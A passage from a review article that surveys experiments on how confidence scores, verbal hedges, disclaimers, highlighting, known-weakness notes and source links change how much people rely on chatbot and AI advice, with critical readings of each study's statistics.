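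This was a simulation using existing ratings, so nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. A press summary from UC Irvine (2025) makes this less clear by describing the phrases in the second experiment as linked to the model's confidence. In real use, people might learn the phrases are informative and rely on them more, or get used to them and rely on them less. The models are also old, and answers from newer ones may give readers different impressions.

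### Percentages, frequencies, labels and hedges

Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. But in the experiment, percentages received the lowest trust ratings. One possible reason is that people can see a 15% chance of error in "85%" but not in "high confidence". One interviewee said he would want 100% for a question about his own health. Percentages may give people a more realistic idea of the risk, so the lower ratings don't necessarily count against them.

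An AI's confidence percentage can also be shown as a frequency, which is a count of similar cases, such as "right in 9 of 10 cases like this one". Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared formats in an online task where people without medical training judged photographs for skin cancer with an AI's help. Recalibrating the AI's percentage had no significant benefit over showing the raw one. People adjusted better to how reliable the AI was when they saw the recalibrated figure as a frequency, and this format also seemed to reduce the influence of their first opinion.

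A frequency, such as "9 of 10 cases like this one", may help because it makes clear what is being counted. Readers are unlikely to think it means that 90% of an answer is right. Frequencies are harder to use in a general chatbot, where a developer would have to decide which past questions are "like this one".

Labels are quicker to read than scores, but they hide the threshold. One product might call 70% "high confidence" and another might require 95%. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to turn scores into familiar categories or suggested actions, and to use numbers where people expect statistics. A flag such as "check this date" follows this advice, and the user does not need to interpret a score.

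Even experts in the subject may not understand uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts tried a tool that forecasts staffing needs, and only 5 of their 44 coded remarks about how it showed uncertainty were positive. One expert asked what the difference was between "this forecast uncertainty and the forecast".

Low scores may also affect people more than high ones. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested a breast-cancer decision tool and found that a low confidence score significantly reduced trust compared with no score, while a high score did not significantly raise it. If that holds for chatbots, a product could leave out high scores with little effect on trust.

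A verbal hedge, such as "I'm not sure", is the easiest format to fit into a chatbot's answer. Steyvers and colleagues showed that people can rank such phrases, but earlier research cited by Warren and colleagues found that people attach very different probabilities to them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging made people less confident in answers but no more accurate, so the hedges seem to have worked as a general caution.

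In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message from real conversations. They used a language model to classify whether the user accepted the answer, asked for support or disputed it. Both asking and disputing were generally more common after hedged answers, with a slight tilt towards asking. The tilt was clearest in technical help, where a hedge may prompt a follow-up question about the problem. It is not possible to tell from the logs whether the hedge caused the response, since models may hedge most on questions where users would have queried the answer anyway.

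The same logs contain many phrases that could reassure people without giving them anything to check. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. Some links may have disappeared when the conversations were saved. Even a real link can lead people to think the AI checked more than it did. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said a link made it seem as if the AI had done research.

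### Can people tell a rule from a learned signal?

None of these studies asked people whether a flag came from a hand-written rule or a trained model. The interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that many could not tell. Someone who thinks "high confidence" means the AI has double-checked is mistaking a learned score for the result of a check, and the label gives them little reason to think otherwise.

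The confusion matters most when there is no flag. A citation that passes a lookup refers to a real case, but one that gets a low risk score from a probe may still be invented. If both appear as unmarked text, a user cannot tell which check, if any, a citation has passed.

Stating a reason could make the difference clear. A reader who sees "This case was not found" knows what the program looked for and what to do next, but one who sees "62% confident" knows neither. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) makes the related point that a confidence score reflects how certain a model is, but does not show that the model can identify why it might be wrong. Warren and colleagues also found that people often wanted to know what a confidence score was based on.

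The reason given for a warning can mislead users if it is not the real one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer, which may give users unjustified confidence. A rule-based lookup avoids this problem because the reason shown is the rule that triggered the flag.

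Explaining why an AI's output is uncertain can make people more confident in it. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw an AI's label for a blood cell with an uncertainty score, and then an explanation of the uncertainty. In four instances, an expert became more confident in the label because the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. With only five participants, this evidence is little more than anecdotal, but it would make sense for people to trust a system that identifies the same difficulties they do.

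These explanations were about a model's uncertainty, which is harder to describe than a failed lookup. People can understand "not found" more easily but still read too much into it. The legal tool that LawNext tested gave the same message for invented cases and for real cases missing from its database, and a lawyer could easily take both to be fakes. A more accurate message would name the database and its gaps, for example, "Not found in Free Law Project's database. Some cases with only a Westlaw number are missing from it."

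## Do general warnings and known-weakness notes change what people rely on?

In experiments, general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have had little or no clear effect on whether people follow its advice. Notes about where a particular AI tends to fail have worked better in some tasks, mainly when people could find the right answer themselves once they knew to doubt the AI. Designers write both in advance, so neither depends on a score for the specific answer a person is reading.

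### The standard notice in a medical trial

ChatGPT's standard notice made no detectable difference to medical students' diagnoses in a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The 186 fourth-year students each read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses. The researchers had made every case ambiguous by including signs of both. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answer. One group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

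Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. With a baseline of 15.3%, that interval covers rates from roughly 8% to 32%, so the trial can't rule out that the notice halved or doubled the rate of changes.

The trial also can't show whether the notice protects people from bad advice, because none of the advice was clearly wrong. So neither switching nor refusing to switch meant that a student relied on the AI too much or too little.

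The students also gave the advice little weight to begin with, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Their average "weight of advice", which runs from 0 for ignoring advice to 1 for adopting it fully, was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research. The comparison is loose because a student choosing between two diagnoses can't move partway towards the advice, as someone estimating a number can. Still, Kıyak and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it further.

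The notice had one possible effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't (p = 0.059). The notice may have made some of them think harder without changing their answers.

### Disclaimers in a tutor's replies

A disclaimer may have helped students in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, a classroom experiment by Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024). They gave 199 computer science students in Canada access to a GPT-4 tutor. For one group, they instructed the tutor to end each reply by mentioning its limitations and asking students to check the answer. The model generated the wording, but the reminder was meant to appear every time, so it was in effect a fixed disclaimer.

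The students first answered a difficult database question on their own, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor often explained this question badly. On average, the students' scores fell by 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, but their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

Students who saw disclaimers lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those who did not. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students with disclaimers also changed slightly fewer of their selections (1.04 against 1.26), but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). They wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22, perhaps because the disclaimers prompted them to give more detail.

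Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers improved performance and recommend them as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance. That is stronger than their figures support. Because the advice was mostly poor, anything that made students follow it less would probably have raised their marks. With a better tutor, the same caution might have lowered them. The researchers also note that the effect of disclaimers may wear off. (Bo's group has separately tested a disclaimer against highlighting.)

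### Lower trust without less influence

A warning can reduce people's trust in AI without making a particular false claim less persuasive. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with US adults, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*.

In the first, with 603 people, most participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of "trickle-down" economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Some saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false. All of them then rated how far they agreed with statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated content.

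The long passage lowered trust in AI, but the short notice had no significant effect on trust. Neither reduced agreement with the article's claims. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the results were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect on agreement as if it had one.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. A longer passage about AI's weaknesses again lowered trust, but its effect on agreement was small and not significant (*d* = 0.25, p = 0.07). Another group read the article and then a 77-word correction. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. It reduced agreement (*d* = 0.36). People who read both the passage and the correction did not differ significantly in agreement from people who had never seen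 the misleading claims.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who read only the general warning distrusted the article but did not know enough economics to find its flaws. If so, the warning made them sceptical without helping them check the article.

The correction and the long passage did not differ significantly in their effect on agreement, so the result does not establish that corrections work and general warnings don't. The passage may have a small effect that groups of about 100 people were too small to detect reliably. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that explanations and reminders of AI error lower the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But those figures measure how credible people find a claim, not whether they act on it.

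Unlike a general warning, a correction requires someone to have already found the error, so a chatbot developer can't write one in advance for every answer. All the articles with warnings were misleading, so the experiments don't show whether the same warnings would make people reject accurate text.

### Notes on where an AI tends to fail

A developer who has tested an AI can write a more specific warning, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried such warnings with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds.

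For each task, one group worked without AI, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with notes. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged 30 items. The AI was simulated so that everyone would see the same number of errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one weak category and 1 of 5 in another. The third group saw notes on the ten items in the weak categories. The gains below are the midpoints of the published intervals.

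| Task | Weak categories | Accuracy with AI and notes, compared with working alone | Did notes improve accuracy in the weak categories, compared with AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher | No |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No |
| Birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | About 8 points higher | Only for woodpeckers |

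The results of this study are more mixed than Blanchard and colleagues suggest when they describe it as showing better error checking and appropriate reliance in all three domains. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with notes than with the AI alone in any task. The notes helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without help, did worse when they saw the AI's mostly wrong answers, and recovered when a note warned them.

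For hotel reviews, the notes contained useful information that people mostly failed to use. Each review was either real or fake, so when the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a note appeared, and otherwise accepted it, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. Even with the notes, the average participant did worse than the AI, which got 22 right. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override an answer they had reason to doubt. A note that the opposite answer is usually right might have worked better.

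The gain on reviews came mainly from the ordinary items, where no note appeared. People may have taken the absence of a note as a sign that they could trust the AI. That was sensible here because the notes covered every weak category, but it would be risky in a real product if the developer had missed one.

People were about 90% accurate on the satellite task without AI, so there was little room for improvement. For reviews and birds, people with notes became more accurate as they worked through the 30 items, which suggests they were learning how to use the notes. The notes did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

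### Teaching people the AI's weak spots

Developers may not know where their AI fails, and users could tire of a note on every weak category. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a program to find the AI's weaknesses, then taught people about them before they started work. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect decisions. People do the task alone and with the AI, which shows how accurate they are and when they choose to use it.
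2. Find groups of similar cases. A program represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. It then looks for groups in which people would make fewer errors if they always used the AI, or always ignored it, than they do now.
3. Describe each group. A language model writes a short description and revises it after seeing cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out. One result was "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions".
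4. Teach. The user tries an example, learns whether they and the AI were right, and then reads the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and both accuracy rates. Lessons that the user got wrong come round again.

The program can also show its advice beside each case during the task. It learns the rules from data, but they are in plain language that a user can read and remember.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, people decided whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. Each condition in this task had about 50 people. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The table shows accuracy.

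| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after lessons and with advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI and advice on each case, without lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). People who had taken them also took less time per image (5.9 seconds against 7.8) and used the AI's answer more often. But simpler lessons, which used groups found by an older method and had no descriptions, led to 80.4% accuracy. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear how much the plain-language rules added to the practice and feedback.

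Everyone in the experiment first read a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image, such as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. People who read only this card, and had no lessons, did no better with the AI than alone. One reason may be that they couldn't know which figure applied when they couldn't tell whether a blurred photograph contained a traffic light. A note on a known weakness helps only if the user can recognise the weak cases without already knowing the answer.

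On the multiple-choice questions, the lessons had no effect. Showing advice without lessons seemed to make people less accurate, though not significantly after correction, and added about six seconds per question. The researchers suggest that people already had some warning, since GPT-3.5 wrote in many of its explanations that the question could not be answered as written. They also point to the wide gap between people and the AI.

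That gap matters because knowing about a weakness helps only if the user has a better alternative. If a note leads people to find their own answers in a share *s* of cases, overall accuracy changes by

*s* × (*h* − *a*)

where *h* is people's accuracy on those cases and *a* is the AI's. Suppose an AI is right on only 50% of tax questions, which make up a tenth of all questions, and its users would be right on 30% if they guessed. A note saying that the AI is weak on tax would be true, but if people responded by guessing, overall accuracy would fall by two percentage points. If they looked up the answers instead and were right 90% of the time, it would rise by four.

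### Do the results hold for newer language models?

The multiple-choice test was the first attempt to extend this approach to LLMs, and it found no benefit. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examined why teaching people about an LLM's weaknesses had not worked better. It sorted the questions in two datasets by labels such as topic and found sizeable groups on which the LLM often failed, so there were patterns to teach. The paper concludes that success depends on better automated methods for finding these patterns.

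In the paper's user study, teaching helped people anticipate when the LLM was likely to be wrong but did not improve the joint accuracy of people and the AI. The paper argues that anticipation is the better measure of teaching. This is reasonable for testing the lesson itself, because joint accuracy also depends on whether people can correct the errors they expect. But joint accuracy matters more to someone who needs a right answer.

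These results are not a replication of the traffic-light or woodpecker findings with an LLM. The studies also used short tasks with a known right answer, whereas a chatbot may write several pages on a subject its user knows little about. A note such as "this model often gets dates wrong" could still help that user decide what to look up, but the studies did not test that.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

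Developers put general warnings in different places. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) studied a German university whose own chatbot warned about false information only on its login page. ChatGPT showed its warning below the text box. The 116 people who regularly used both reported fewer hallucinations from the university's chatbot. They may have been less watchful because the chat page had no warning, but the university's logo could have had the same effect, and the two systems had different settings.

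Some warnings appear in the answer itself, such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice". These have become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, but not advice to see a doctor.

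| Year of model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and individual models differ widely from the averages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers. But by 2025 all four models tested were close to zero, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

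The paper also reports that disclaimers on questions about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure does not match the paper's own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is still a decline, but a much smaller one.

Disclaimers did not always appear where a mistake would do the most harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Someone writing a rule by hand to add disclaimers on certain topics would probably have included drugs among the first.

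Sharma and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces, not the chatbots' websites, so their results don't cover fixed notices such as the one below ChatGPT's text box. Such a notice could still appear beside an answer that contained no disclaimer.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) analysed 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found that 11% said the model was not qualified, while 85% recommended seeing a professional. In 21 of the models, fewer than 2% of answers had the disclaimer. It was more common in answers to patients and caregivers (14%) than to clinicians (6%), and most common when people asked about medication (21%). The 11% does not show a recovery from the 2025 figure of 0.97%, because the questions, models and counting methods all differed. The results do suggest that models that rarely say they are unqualified may still often refer people to a professional.

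### Should medical disclaimers come back?

The case for leaving out general warnings is that they have shown little effect on what people do and take up space that more specific warnings could use. Unlike "I am not a doctor", advice to see a doctor also gives the reader something to do.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to drop disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study by Sharma and colleagues, suggests that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so increases use. This is an outsider's view of the companies' motives.

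Among the image models that Sharma and colleagues tested, those that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. But *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, found that the risk in ChatGPT's health advice did not decline in newer versions. In the high-risk cases it examined, the model adapted its tone and content to information about the user but did not add warnings or referrals. An LLM scored the risk, and the study did not track what happened to the users.

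Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is and how easily the user could misunderstand. They measured how often disclaimers appeared, not whether they helped anyone. The trial by Kıyak and colleagues doesn't settle whether such disclaimers help, because it tested a general notice on medical students who were already wary of the AI. The disclaimers in the tutor experiment were closer to what Sharma and colleagues propose, since they were part of the replies, but the result was only suggestive and concerned database questions.

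A disclaimer may also do more for the company than for the user, by making the user responsible for finding errors. Some students in the tutor experiment objected to this, and one wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes. But a disclaimer may give the company only limited legal protection. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

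## Do signals tied to a particular answer change what people rely on?

Signals attached to a particular answer, such as highlighted words or the phrase "I'm not sure, but", can change how often people accept it. Several have made people accept fewer wrong answers, but some also made them reject more right ones, and one increased agreement with the AI. The signals have seldom improved people's final decisions, but links to accurate sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

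In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than current models are, because researchers needed enough wrong answers to study. Some researchers also chose which answers to flag rather than using a detector. Those experiments show how people react to a warning, but not whether a real detector would flag the right answers.

### A disclaimer against highlighting

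The group that ran the tutor experiment also compared a disclaimer directly with a signal computed from the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people in the US two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Each person saw the advice in one of four forms:

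- plain advice with a short explanation
- the same advice followed by a fixed disclaimer, which asked people to verify it
- the same advice with uncertain words highlighted
- an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it supported

The highlighting was based on token probabilities. Words turned pink if the model gave them a probability below about 61%, and red if below about 37%. The researchers then tidied the highlights by hand.

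The researchers staged the quality of the LSAT advice by having the model argue for a wrong option in half of it. The highlights were computed and showed where the model had been unsure of its next word, which may have had little to do with whether the recommended answer was right.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. Advice is "helpful" if it would have improved that answer and "unhelpful" otherwise. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as following it.

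| Form of advice | LSAT: helpful advice followed | LSAT: unhelpful advice followed | Jars: helpful advice followed | Jars: unhelpful advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and the implicit answer both significantly reduced over-reliance. People also followed less of the helpful advice, but those drops were not significant. On the jar task, the implicit answer reduced the use of helpful and unhelpful advice by similar amounts. People had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many seem to have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

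Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of helpful advice people followed divided by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and nothing else improved it significantly on either task.

That single success is weak evidence. The researchers tested the ratio 12 times, because they analysed the jars under three definitions of following advice. They did not correct for multiple tests, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the four forms either. Across all four, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

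It is also unclear how the disclaimer could have helped, because it was the same for every answer, like the notice in the medical-student trial. The researchers had asked people not to look anything up, and those who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't, which suggests that it didn't make them think harder.

Highlighting had other drawbacks. People who saw it took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. In the jar task, the share who fully adopted a helpful estimate fell from 47% to 30% (p = 0.02), though people still moved part of the way towards it.

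### Does a better signal make highlighting work?

Token probability may be the wrong thing to highlight, because it partly reflects word choice. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared highlighting AI-written code based on token probability with highlighting the code that programmers were most likely to edit. Bo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that predicted edits are the better guide, and call their own use of token probabilities naive.

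Predicted edits have a practical advantage because they show a programmer where work is likely to be needed. But *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) reports that some people in that experiment wondered why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes and thought it should not show them.

Token probabilities have done better in at least one other setting. Spatharioti and colleagues colour-coded the doubtful parts of answers from an AI search tool, and Bo and colleagues report that this reduced over-reliance. The result may have been better because a person looking up a fact can search again for a highlighted figure, whereas someone reading an argument about a logic puzzle has nothing to look up. But the experiments also differed in their questions, models and displays.

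Do and Geyer tested what happens if a product hides doubtful content instead of marking it. In their experiment, 148 people each answered questions about four AI-written texts. They saw the original text or one of four alternatives:

- doubtful content highlighted in orange
- reliable content highlighted in blue
- doubtful content removed and replaced with "[..]"
- doubtful content reworded to be vague

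For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s" in the vague version. A language model made these versions by rewriting each false fact and combining the results into a sentence.

People trusted the AI more when it removed or blurred doubtful content than when it highlighted that content, and they rated the answers as no worse. Because this result is about trust, it doesn't show how often people accepted right answers or how often they accepted wrong ones.

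The flags were also much more accurate than those a product is likely to have. For the vague version, people had labelled each fact as true or false, and the researchers corrected the rewritten text by hand. The vague text was more accurate than the original, so readers had good reason to trust it more. With an ordinary detector, some errors would stay in the text in full detail, and some true details would disappear.

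Hiding content also affects what the reader can check. Someone who sees an orange "1950" can look up the date, and someone who sees "[..]" at least knows that something is missing. If the wording is vague instead, the reader can't tell that the AI left out a more specific claim because its confidence was low.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A verbal hedge improved people's final answers in a larger experiment, even though the researchers had placed the hedges at random. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written in July 2023, four right and four wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search the internet.

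One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's in all four groups.

| Group | Same answer as the AI when it was right | Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
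|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 52% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 60% | 68% |
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which was not significant. The analysis that separated right answers from wrong ones was exploratory, so its figures are less certain than the totals.

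The hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong, so they could only have helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people said they did their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also accepted 56% of the wrong answers without a hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw hedges. Frequent hedging may have made them warier of the AI in general.

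First-person hedges may have had a stronger effect because they led people to attribute the uncertainty to the AI. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned its own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People who saw the impersonal version more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. But those who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

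The benefit of hedging depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the first-person group, people accepted hedged answers less often, by three or four percentage points when the answer was right and about eight when it was wrong. A first-person hedge therefore improves accuracy only if at least roughly three in ten hedged answers are wrong. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 12 points on right answers and raised it by 15 on wrong ones, so at least about 44% of hedged answers must be wrong for them to help. In the experiment, half were wrong.

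Sadi and colleagues found that 64% of the ordinary answers containing hedges were wrong, so those hedges would pass both tests. Hedges from a more accurate model might fail at least one.

The group without AI did at least as well as any other. In that group, 93% searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who had an AI without hedges. The AI's answers largely replaced people's own searches, and adding hedges brought back only some of them. Searching would have compared less favorably with an AI that was right more than half the time.

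A hedge may also prompt people to open a source. In a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, described in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants checked 70% of citations after a hedge and 30% without one. Participants adopted 58% of the answers whose citation turned out to be relevant and 16% of those whose citation turned out to be irrelevant. The researchers staged both the hedges and the irrelevant citations.

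With six participants and no significance tests, this is weak evidence at most, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that when people did not check the citation, they adopted about 99% of the answers with irrelevant citations but only about 62% of the answers with relevant ones. Without opening the citation, they should have had little way to tell the two apart. Sohn and colleagues also made half of the AI's answers wrong, but they do not report how often people adopted right and wrong answers. People who reject an answer because its citation is irrelevant could be rejecting a correct answer.

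### Scores on words, steps and whole answers

Real scores from a model did not improve people's answers in an experiment very similar to the one on hedges. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. People could follow links or use a Google search panel beside the answer. Each person saw one of three displays or none.

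| Display | Signal | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Bar for the whole answer | Model's stated uncertainty | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of the reasoning steps | Stated uncertainty for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Red shading on words | Token probability | 89% | 57% | 65% |

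No display improved accuracy. Shading individual words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. If the AI were usually right, a display like this would make people more accurate on average without helping them find its errors.

To explain why red marks made people more willing to accept an answer, Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on individual words offered local reassurance. If only a few words are red, a reader may take the rest as safe, including a false statement that the model generated with high confidence. Similarly, Do and Geyer report that in an earlier experiment by Do and colleagues, people trusted the AI more when highlights showed how factual each part of an answer was than when there were no highlights.

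The diagram showed the AI's main claim, the arguments for and against it, and a score for each. People who saw it agreed with the AI about as often as those with no display, but the reported rate of clicking on links fell from 56% to 32%, and the rate of web searches from 34% to 25%. One person said the AI had already summarised the key information. For some people, reading the diagram seems to have replaced checking, although the arguments and scores all came from the same model that wrote the answer.

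The single bar did not significantly change agreement or checking, but both the bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own final answers.

The signal and the display changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used percentages the model stated. People could also adjust the shading so that only words above a chosen level of uncertainty stayed red. A bar based on token probabilities, or shading based on stated confidence, might have worked differently. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. That makes the test realistic, but it cannot show that marking words is worse than marking whole answers.

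Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The text says people without a display agreed with 51.7% of the wrong answers, but the table gives 47.2%. Word shading raised agreement with wrong answers by about 6 or 11 points, depending on which source is used. The text's figures fit better with the overall agreement rate of 67%.

The figures for link clicks are harder to interpret. The text gives an overall figure of 31.8% for people who saw the diagram, but 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The overall figure should fall between those two. One interval for link clicks in the table extends to 103.3%, which is impossible for a share of questions, so the table may show the number of clicks instead. The diagram still seems to have discouraged people from opening links, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

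Random hedges improved accuracy and real scores did not, even though both experiments took their medical questions from the same collection and let people open links and search. One possible reason is that a first-person hedge is a clear sign to be careful, whereas a score needs interpretation, and people read "confidence" in several ways. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment on scores, some participants said that they did not understand how the AI had arrived at its certainty. The participants in that experiment may also have been more careful to begin with. They accepted 52% of the wrong answers with no display, compared with 67% in the experiment on hedges, so there was less over-reliance to remove.

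### Links and visible contradictions

A link to a source lets readers check an answer, but it isn't a flag because it doesn't warn them that the answer may be wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links on 308 people in the US, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

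Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to each question, and the researchers decided which one a person saw. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real pages that were mostly accurate.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
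| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so they helped some people tell the two apart instead of just making them more cautious.

Adding an explanation to the links undid much of their benefit on wrong answers. People accepted 77% of the wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw only the answer, but they also accepted more right answers than with links alone. If an AI is usually right, showing both could still lead to the largest number of correct decisions.

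Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one for the wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, well short of two thirds. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

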